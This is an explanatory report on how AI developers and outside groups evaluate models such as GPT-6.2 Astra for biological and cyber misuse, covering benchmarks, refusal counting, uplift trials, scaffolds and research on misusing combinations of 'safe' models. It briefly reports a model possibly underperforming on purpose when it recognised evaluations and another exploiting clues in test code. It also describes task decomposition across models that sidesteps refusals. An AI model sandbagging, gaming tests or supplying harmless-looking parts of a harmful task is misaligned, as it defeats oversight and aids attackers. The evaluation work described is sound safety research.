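In the expert-led trials, Astra had research tools, the web and its subagents, so OpenAI tested much more than its ability to answer questions. But the experts were not allowed to contribute ideas. OpenAI notes that most research of this kind pairs an AI agent with a person who directs it and keeps it away from dead ends. A skilled criminal would do the same, and could achieve more than Astra did alone.

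In the safeguard tests, attackers tried to make Astra provide prohibited help. OpenAI does not describe a trial in which they could also use another developer's less protected model. An attacker with both models might not need a jailbreak. Astra helps ordinary users review code for security, and the weaknesses it finds may interest attackers as well as defenders. If an attacker took Astra's permitted answer to the other model and asked for the help Astra refuses, a test of Astra's refusals would record no failure.

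How much this adds to the risk depends on whether a weaker model can do the remaining part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is one generation older, failed to complete the Zero Energy attack alone in every run. The institute did not test whether it could have finished an attack with some permitted help from Astra.

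## GPT-6.2 Astra: assessing a model for biological misuse

The evidence on whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, could help someone make a biological weapon is indirect, because testers cannot let it do so and then check whether the weapon works. They can test for cyber misuse more directly by letting a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy. Much of the difficulty in assessing biological misuse lies in deciding how much danger the indirect evidence indicates.

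### Testing without building a weapon

The quickest tests are written questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to cover knowledge that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists between four and ten statements. The model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged about 22%.

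Troubleshooting tasks come closer to laboratory work. For one of its tests, OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used, introduce a mistake and describe the failed result. The model has to find and correct the mistake. The 52 procedures are not available online, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling a published answer.

Other tests use a proxy, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. For example, a model might predict the result of an experiment that scientists have finished but not published, so that testers can check the prediction without doing anything hazardous. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test of this kind that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another proxy test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work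 on harmless organisms, recovering from its own mistakes without human guidance. This simulation is relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about production without human intervention, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

Developers also invite specialists to question a version of the model that does not refuse. Researchers run uplift trials too, comparing novices who use the model with novices who work without it. These trials measure uplift most directly, but they take far longer than a set of questions.

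### Tests for the High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biological tests into those that inform the High rating, those that inform the Critical rating, and those that are only informational. For High, OpenAI relies on troubleshooting tests because it believes practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. For Critical, which mainly concerns experts and new threats, it tests prediction and design.

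GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table shows the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September, to give a sense of scale. For the High tests, the second figure counts every refusal as a correct answer. For the Critical tests, the table gives the better result where OpenAI tested two versions of the model.

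| Rating | What the test measures | Warning level | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | 56%; 63% with refusals |
| High | Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 41%; 45% with refusals |
| High | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63%; 90% with refusals |
| High | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48%; 63% with refusals |
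| Critical | Predicting how changes affect a harmless virus | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Critical | Predicting how changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predicting how test viruses that cannot replicate interact with cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predicting how viruses of bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

One of these results depends on how refusals are counted. On the 60 questions about practical knowledge, GPT-6 Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI counts the refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit of 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, and that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both figures exceed the warning level, but the raw score of 63% does not. A developer that reported only raw scores could make a model look less capable by training it to refuse more.

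With refusals included, GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four High warning levels. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning they can no longer measure much improvement. It rated the model High as a precaution and noted that laboratory trials might eventually change that conclusion. OpenAI has reasoned this way since 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

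None of the Critical results reached its warning level. OpenAI set three of those levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.59 on the protein test is safe or that one scoring 0.61 could help design a weapon.

OpenAI reached the same conclusion for GPT-6.2 Astra, rating it High for biology and chemistry but not Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, but he is not confident.

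OpenAI also ran a new exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw out sensitive ideas about threats from a version without biological safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It had trouble combining known concepts into anything new. However, the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for an idea. A specialist would ask more precise questions and recognise a promising answer. The exercise is therefore better evidence that the model will not give a beginner a new idea than that it cannot help a specialist develop one.

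### SecureBio's assessment, 26 October to 13 November

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. It tested several versions of the model. One had no biological safeguards. Another was still trained by OpenAI to refuse but ran without the system classifiers. Others had the full safeguards planned for the public product.

The model's abilities had not changed dramatically. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the version without classifiers scored about 61% on the VCT and the same on an updated edition that is harder to pass by shortcuts. That was roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. The newer model improved modestly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. When SecureBio asked the version without classifiers to rebuild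 published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, the rebuilt tools achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the task.

The safeguard tests gave a surprising result on one SecureBio benchmark, which consists of requests for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all these requests even with the classifiers off, but the new version refused only 2.1%.

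That figure slightly overstates the failure, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and then went on helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that someone could still apply the advice to dangerous material.

SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. It received updated release candidates on 6 November. The updated model refused every request in the benchmark with the classifiers off. The versions with production safeguards had refused every request all along, because the system classifiers blocked them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

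An ordinary customer openly making one of these requests would therefore have got no help even from the early version. The weakness would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or if OpenAI had turned them off for an approved user. The early model would then have answered nearly all such requests, while the updated one might refuse them. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic's contractors worked without biological classifiers for eleven months.

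The episode is good evidence for letting outsiders test a model before release. OpenAI had time to change the model, and SecureBio could check the change. SecureBio also chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. The changed model got a perfect score on the benchmark that exposed the problem, but it might have learned to recognise that particular task. Refusals of new requests of the same kind would be stronger evidence that the change worked.

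Refusal rates also vary widely between kinds of request, so a model that refuses every request on one benchmark can still give many unsafe answers on another. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with the system filters off, that earlier model refused 66% of a set of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

Brief access to a model suits some tests better than others. One benchmark run was enough to reveal a missing refusal, but finding a new jailbreak can take a long time and many failed attempts. In April 2026, SecureBio had one week to assess earlier OpenAI models. It did not systematically test their resistance to jailbreaks and was unsure whether the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had a week between receiving the release candidates and delivering its final report, and OpenAI released the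 model four days later. If SecureBio had found a serious new problem that week, OpenAI would have had to fix it in a hurry or postpone the release.

### Trials with novices

SecureBio's 18 days of testing could not show whether a beginner would get further in a real laboratory with AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of that question. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 novices access to AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone.

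Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI somewhat reducing a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

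So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If access to AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It does not rule out a smaller increase, which could still matter if many people tried.

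Trials of written work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

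Anthropic had found a smaller effect in 2025, when it asked two groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and people with only the internet scored 25%. The first group's average was about 2.5 times as high, while Anthropic had said that a fivefold increase would significantly raise the risk. The ratio is imprecise because the groups were small.

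Together, the trials suggest that AI helped novices far more with answers and plans than with physical work. This may be partly because a model cannot see a participant's hands or notice a mistake they don't mention. The laboratory trial was also more demanding, because one bad step can ruin an experiment, while a plan can earn marks for each sound section.

### From a benchmark score to real danger

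GPT-6.2 Astra's VCT score is almost three times the expert average, but that does not make the model three times as useful as a virologist. Written tests present a problem that someone has already identified and described. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that benchmarks built from figures chosen for scientific papers may miss this. A novice may not know which observations to report, and the model can only use the information it is given.

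A response can also score highly and still have practical weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both parts of its DNA-screening benchmark. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's experts doubted the response's efficiency and reliability, which left it unclear whether the approach would work in practice. Some tests also contain clues to the answers. OpenAI retired one after noticing that some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

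OpenAI points out in *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, which is another reason to think that scores overstate the danger. Suppose an attacker must complete ten steps and has a 70% chance at each. If the steps are independent and a failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all ten is under 3%. Even excellent help with one step would leave the attempt unlikely to succeed.

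The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If a model raised the chance of success at each step from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing the chain would rise to almost 11%, nearly four times as high. The improvement at any single step might be hard to detect in a laboratory trial. An attacker could also repeat a failed step, so a long chain is less of an obstacle than the calculation implies.

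The tests may also understate the danger. They give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and novices in a trial may have little practice with AI, while an attacker could spend months learning to use it, work with others or bring in a specialised biology model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, so Mowshowitz worries that it may have deliberately underperformed in the biological tests, although no one has shown that it did.

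The age of the trials adds to the uncertainty, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, more than a year before GPT-6.2 Astra. Better models might have closed the gap between written and physical work, for instance by interpreting photographs of a failed experiment more accurately, or they might have improved mainly at written answers. The benchmark scores cannot show which happened.

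The argument that scores overstate the danger is strong against the claim that a high score proves a novice could succeed, but it gives much less support to the claim that a high-scoring model is safe. Developers could once reasonably argue from low scores that a model could not help much, because a model that cannot answer a question about a failed experiment is unlikely to help someone fix one. GPT-6.2 Astra scores far too well for that argument, and the existing trials are too small and too old to support the same conclusion. OpenAI's precautionary High rating is therefore easier to defend than a firm claim that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

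OpenAI would learn more from a larger laboratory trial with current models than from a few more points on the VCT, but the trial would run into the timing problem that Anthropic gave as one reason for rewriting its policy. The 2025 trial took a summer to run and its results appeared in 2026, whereas SecureBio had only 18 days for its work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

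## The same model with more computing time, better tools or a specialised partner

SecureBio got different refusal rates from GPT-6.2 Astra depending on which safeguards were on. A model's abilities also vary with its computing time and tools, so a test score describes the model in one configuration. For example, OpenAI sells separate "Pro" versions of its main models, which cost more, take longer and do better on hard problems.

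### What OpenAI tests before it sells a Pro version

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described the Pro version as the same model using "parallel test time compute". This usually means that the model works out several answers at once, then picks or combines the best. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. With ten independent attempts, its chance of success rises to 89% if it can recognise a correct answer, but stays at 20% if it can't and picks at random. Extra attempts should therefore help most where a model can quickly check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds, which it can't do for a laboratory procedure.

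OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), Mahajan and a co-author objected that Pro, the stronger version, had no published safety tests. They had noticed the gap while preparing a study of another model, when they accidentally ran a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version, a mistake that cost them $6,000. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools.

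Mahajan and a co-author found no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, introduces the Instant and Thinking versions but not Pro. The pair guess that for at least two months GPT-5.2 Pro was the best model in the world at biology tasks with both helpful and harmful uses.

Their evidence on GPT-5.4 is less direct. They showed that Pro beat the leading Google and Anthropic models on four of five general benchmarks but did not compare it with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so their figures do not measure how much ability the system card missed. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers protect it. After readers pointed out that OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since o3-pro, Mahajan and the co-author added a correction accepting that Pro is probably the Thinking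 model with extra software and computing time. They stood by their recommendations because the combination can still do more than the model alone. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had objected to o3-pro's lack of a card on similar grounds, arguing that developers publish "system cards" because the model isn't the only thing that matters.

OpenAI does test Pro versions in some cases. For GPT-5, it treated the Thinking version's safety results as good evidence about Pro and did not repeat most of the tests. It did test Pro on biology, because the Thinking version was near the High threshold and more computing time could raise the scores. In April 2026, OpenAI said it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Mowshowitz called the published testing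 of GPT-5.5 "pretty thin" and doubted that it would have revealed new dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's reasoning is more convincing for refusals than for abilities. Two versions with the same parameters may well refuse similar requests, but customers pay for Pro because it can solve problems that the ordinary version cannot. Tests of the ordinary version are a good guide to Pro's abilities only if testers gave the ordinary version a comparable amount of computing, with many attempts at each task and a way to choose among them.

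In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", and safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest settings in use. The low settings represent what most people use, but someone planning an attack would probably choose the highest, where a refusal rate measured at low effort may not apply. The "upper bound" also holds only for the software and number of attempts tested, and under its own framework OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound.

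OpenAI published curves showing how GPT-5.6 performed at different levels of effort, instead of single scores. If a curve is still rising at the highest level tested, readers can expect a Pro version or a patient attacker to do better.

### A better scaffold

A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that sends a model a task, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and repeats. After hundreds of steps, the record can become too long for the model to read in full, so the scaffold has to select which parts to keep.

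ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, shows how much a model's scaffold can affect its results. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

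| Model | Scaffold | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that where both scaffolds led to a solution, the adapter runs used about half as much text and were more than three times as fast. A better scaffold, like more computing time, can therefore get more from a model, and here the scaffold mattered much more.

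Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard scaffold. The Next Web acknowledged that it had made the same comparison. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had "puzzled" OpenAI's staff because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. They tripled its score by keeping its earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold.

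A developer has good reason to investigate a disappointing score on a public benchmark, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is welcome because it means fewer safeguards and an easier release. The staff who run these tests need to question low scores just as carefully, even though nobody in the company is likely to complain about them.

Outsiders can build better scaffolds too. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, reported that its scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The two figures may not come from the same set of games, so the true gain could be smaller. But Anthropic did not have to change the model, and anyone can download the scaffold.

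ARC-AGI-3 may exaggerate how much a good scaffold would help a model attack a network, because its puzzle games depend so heavily on remembering what earlier moves revealed. But a long intrusion also depends on memory, since an attacker has to keep track of which machines and passwords have already failed. If a developer had set a warning level of 80% on a test like this one, Astra would have scored well below it with one scaffold and well above it with the other.

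### A general model that operates biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI systems that specialise in molecules. Some predict a protein's shape, and others propose new proteins that should attach to a chosen target. They can be far more precise than a chatbot at these tasks, but the user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the input and decide which results are worth making in a laboratory.

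A general model can do much of the work of operating a specialised tool. It can read the scientific literature, write the code to run the tool, discard weak results and try again. Together, the model and the tool may let a beginner do what once required training, or let a specialist search through many more designs. A developer that tests only the general model would miss the better designs the tool can produce, and one that tests only the tool would be assuming that users already know how to operate it.

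Pairing a general model with specialised biology tools is already an ordinary product feature. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a plugin that connects its models to more than 50 databases, literature sources and biology tools. All users can run it with the company's general models.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, describes two tests that involve design tools. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology and drug research, and version 5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training on biological data. In the first test, the model had to identify which one of five similar proteins attaches to a target. AlphaFold 2, a widely used structure predictor, had confidently rated all five as likely to attach, but laboratory results showed that only one did. The model had the predicted structures, a computer and a web browser. A random guess would be right 20% of the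 time. OpenAI proposed 50% as the level at which it would become concerned, because completing a long chain of steps requires a fairly high success rate at each one.

In the second test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 designed DNA sequences meant to bind proteins that control gene activity. OpenAI compared them with designs from Ledidi, a free program. The model fell well short of winning 80% of the comparisons, the level OpenAI set for significant ability.

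The protein test is closer to what an attacker could do, because it measures how much the model's judgement adds after a tool has narrowed the choice. The DNA test compares the model with a tool, Ledidi. A model that performs worse than Ledidi might still be able to run it for a beginner, so the poor result is weak evidence about what the model and tool could achieve together. Neither test measured uplift, because neither involved human participants.

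General models are also becoming less dependent on specialised tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that these models can design proteins through reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence that the designed proteins attached to five targets. SecureBio had also found that GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological tools from their scientific papers. A toolmaker that withholds a risky program may therefore delay a capable user less than before.

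### GPT-Rosalind-6: a specialised model with restricted access

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers the same eight kinds of biological test (four on laboratory skills and four on prediction) that OpenAI used to rate GPT-6 Astra. This makes the specialised model easier to compare with the general one.

The eight tests exclude the two from June that involved design tools, even though scientists use GPT-Rosalind with such tools. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, published two weeks before the addendum, offers the model to universities together with a workbench for running specialised programs. OpenAI could still have let the model use design tools in the prediction tests. But to learn how much combining them adds, it would need to compare the model and tool together with each one alone.

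The addendum lists trust-based access among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6, alongside the model's own behaviour and the systems around it. According to the June card, access was especially important for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because OpenAI had trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse. It was still supposed to refuse malicious requests whose answers would help someone make a weapon, but unlike OpenAI's main models, it had no automated monitors to block dangerous answers as it wrote them.

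OpenAI instead examined each organisation that applied for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, including its purpose, intended use, governance and security. Approved customers had to limit access to staff who needed the model and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI looked for signs of misuse afterwards and could withdraw access. These measures suit researchers whose legitimate questions would constantly set off ordinary filters. But OpenAI offers the series to eligible organisations worldwide, so it has to trust many customers to choose and supervise the staff who use it. Screening was weak at some of Anthropic's vendors, which is a reason to check how well such arrangements work.

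The card also includes results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which ran with roughly ten times the computing budget. It did better on the tests of virology and threat creation than the specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI had not specifically trained in those subjects. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better than GPT-5.5 at its intended work, scoring 63.2% against 55.8% on a test of real laboratory procedures. Tight restrictions on the specialised model made sense mainly because it refused less and had no real-time blocking, rather than because it scored highest on every dangerous task. A developer that worried only about specialised models could overlook the risk from a general model with more computing time.

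### Which configurations to test

Developers can fairly object that they cannot test everything. Toolome's *The directory of AI tools for biology* listed 327 tools in November 2026. Combining one general model with any two of these tools would give more than 53,000 configurations, before testers varied the prompts or the computing time. Many of the tools, however, have no plausible use in making a weapon. A single run of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars. Developers also cannot test scaffolds that have not been built yet.

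Real use also reveals problems that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use, so it could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access. These problems came from a model acting on its own, but gradual release could reveal new kinds of misuse in the same way.

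The objection is much weaker for Pro. OpenAI designs, prices and sells that configuration, so testing it adds one version to the list rather than thousands. The objection is stronger for combinations that strangers assemble after release, and developers need some way to account for those without testing each one.

Developers could test models with the best publicly available tools. Under its framework, OpenAI already aims to use the best available scaffolds, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show why a developer should try several before accepting a low score. For biology, a developer could choose a few design tools that match the hardest steps in its threat models. This would leave most combinations untested, but an attacker is more likely to use a popular tool that works well than an obscure one.

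A safety margin allows for tools that will appear later. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level for a similar reason. Choosing the size of the margin is difficult, which is why Anthropic dropped its own sixfold margin. On ARC-AGI-3, a margin would have needed to be 37 percentage points to cover the difference between Astra's two scaffolds. If the dangerous level were 80%, a model that scored 43% would then have needed the stronger safeguards, and so would many harmless models. A developer could base the margin on how much its earlier models improved after release, but one unusually good scaffold could still improve a model by more than that.

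Developers can also retest a model when its performance rises by a set amount. Retesting only when a new version comes out would miss cases like Opus 5, which improved because someone else wrote better software. A better trigger might be a ten-point rise on a public benchmark for agents, whatever the cause. Developers could also notice the improvement in regular reviews of all released models, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, though possibly months later.

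Mahajan and a co-author propose that an existing organisation assign one to three people to run a standard set of tests as soon as a major model comes out without a substantial system card. The same team could repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears. However, it would mostly be testing the public product, where refusals can hide what the model is able to do.

Retesting after release helps less with an open-weight model, because people will already have copies by the time better scaffolding reveals a dangerous ability. Its developer therefore needs a larger safety margin before release.

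## An experiment: misuse of two models that are each judged safe

A specialised biology tool gives a general model more ability. A second general model, such as a weaker open-weight one that people have retrained not to refuse, can supply what the first will not. If each model can do only part of a harmful task, testing either one alone may show no danger.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024, revised for the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether an attacker could misuse two models that are each judged safe, without a jailbreak. Their pairs of models completed several kinds of harmful task much more often than either model did alone. In the best-known result, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% and 0% for the two models separately.

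### What counts as misuse by combination

In the paper's threat model, an attacker has a set of models and wants a particular harmful result, such as working malicious code. At each turn, the attacker uses everything learned so far to pick a model and send it a request, then reads the answer. The attacker wins if, within a fixed number of turns, an answer meets the definition of the harmful result. If the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary misuse that developers already test for.

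In the 2025 version, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a malicious task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself. They chose this definition because it matches how developers usually test. They also considered calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful output. By that standard, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it would correct a threatening letter. A powerful new model that always refused harmful requests would count as safe, even if its harmless answers gave someone with an older model a dangerous new ability.

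Combining models helps only an attacker who is limited in some way, since an expert who can write the malicious code unaided doesn't need either model. The researchers mainly studied automated attacks, where the limit is that a person must set the strategy in advance and can't step in to fix a failed attempt.

The experiment used two methods to divide tasks between the models. In manual decomposition, a person splits a task into a difficult but harmless part for the strong model and an easy but harmful part for the weak one. In automated decomposition, the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original task. With either method, the strong model never receives the harmful request.

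### Two models in the treasure hunt

Suppose the town's chatbot solves the ciphers in 90% of attempts but always refuses to help locate the prize. An older open-weight model never refuses, but it solves the ciphers in only 5% of attempts. If it is given the solutions, it locates the prize 80% of the time.

| What the newcomer uses | Solves the ciphers | Locates the prize | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
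| Chatbot alone | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Older model alone | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Chatbot for the ciphers, older model for the location | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the older model works as well from the chatbot's solutions as from its own. If the company considered a 10% success rate dangerous, both models would pass when tested alone. Training the chatbot to refuse more firmly would change nothing, because it already refuses every request about the prize. Its help with ciphers, which it gives to anyone, raises the newcomer's chance from 4% to 72%.

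### Code with a hidden flaw

In the first real task, the models had to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. An attacker might slip such a program into public software and exploit it later. Jones and colleagues used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 tests. The strong models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from largest to smallest. The weak models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral AI. The researchers tried all fifteen pairs of one strong and one weak model.

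They also tested each model alone in two ways. First they asked for the flawed program in a single request. Then they split the task as they did for the pairs but gave both parts to the same model. Without this second baseline, they couldn't have told whether a gain came from pairing the models or only from splitting the task.

| Weak model | Alone, single request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
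|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% with both methods.

Llama 2 70B provides the clearest evidence, because both models in the pair almost always failed alone. Mistral 7B reached the highest success rate, but it already succeeded in about a quarter of the tests without help, so it is hard to call it safe for this task. Pairing it with Opus roughly doubled its success rate. Mixtral gained little from Opus, and with Haiku it did slightly worse than alone.

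The refusal rates help explain these differences. Opus refused every time, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its programming ability. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the single requests but only 3% when it did both parts of a split task. It still nearly always failed, which suggests that it was not capable enough. Llama 2 13B refused 84% of the time even after Opus had done the difficult part, and that pair did worse than Opus with the smaller Llama 2 7B. Refusal training in the weak model can therefore hinder this kind of misuse, at least until someone removes it.

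The paper concludes that the risk grows as either model improves. For this task, the evidence that improving the weak model raises the risk is better than the evidence for the strong model. When the researchers paired Llama 2 70B with Haiku instead of Opus as the strong model, the success rate was 39.0% instead of 42.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Images, hacking scripts and political messages

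The researchers again used manual decomposition to produce sexually explicit images of adults, with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as the strong model and the open-weight Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the weak one. They used automated decomposition for 130 tasks that required a malicious script. The table shows each model's better result when used alone and, for the scripts, the result from the best-performing pair of models.

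| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images, ordinary activities | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Explicit images, yoga | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Malicious scripts, Mixtral and Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The researchers rated the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They used GPT-4 to judge the code and the scripts, and they admit that some of them struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. GPT-4 may have passed programs that would fail in practice, but if it was equally lenient with every method, that would not explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The gain for scripts is smaller and less certain, and Mistral 7B rose only from 2.3% to 5.4% with help from Opus.

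In the last task, Mistral 7B and Opus wrote tweets meant to lower particular users' opinions of a politician. The pair did better than either model alone, and its advantage grew from 5% for a single user to 33% when the same tweets had to influence two users. However, GPT-4 simulated the users' reactions, using old tweets from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation. The result is therefore weak evidence about real persuasion.

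The researchers made only limited attempts to jailbreak the strong models. A skilled attacker might have got more from Opus alone than from any pair, so its 0% does not measure how well it resists attack. The experiment shows what an attacker of fixed, modest skill gains from a second model. Its procedures were also simple and fixed. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound, since an attacker could have the weak model question the strong one repeatedly or train the weak model to question it more effectively.

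### Measuring what harmless answers reveal

A month after the first version of that paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024; ICLR conference, 2025) offered a theory of the same problem. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to force a model to give a forbidden answer and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to work out the forbidden answer from permitted ones and can succeed partially.

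To measure that degree, the paper compares how confident the attacker is in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after consulting the guarded model:

leakage = *p*(after) × log[*p*(after) / *p*(before)]

If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The second figure is small because the formula multiplies by the final confidence, and this attacker still almost certainly believes a wrong answer.

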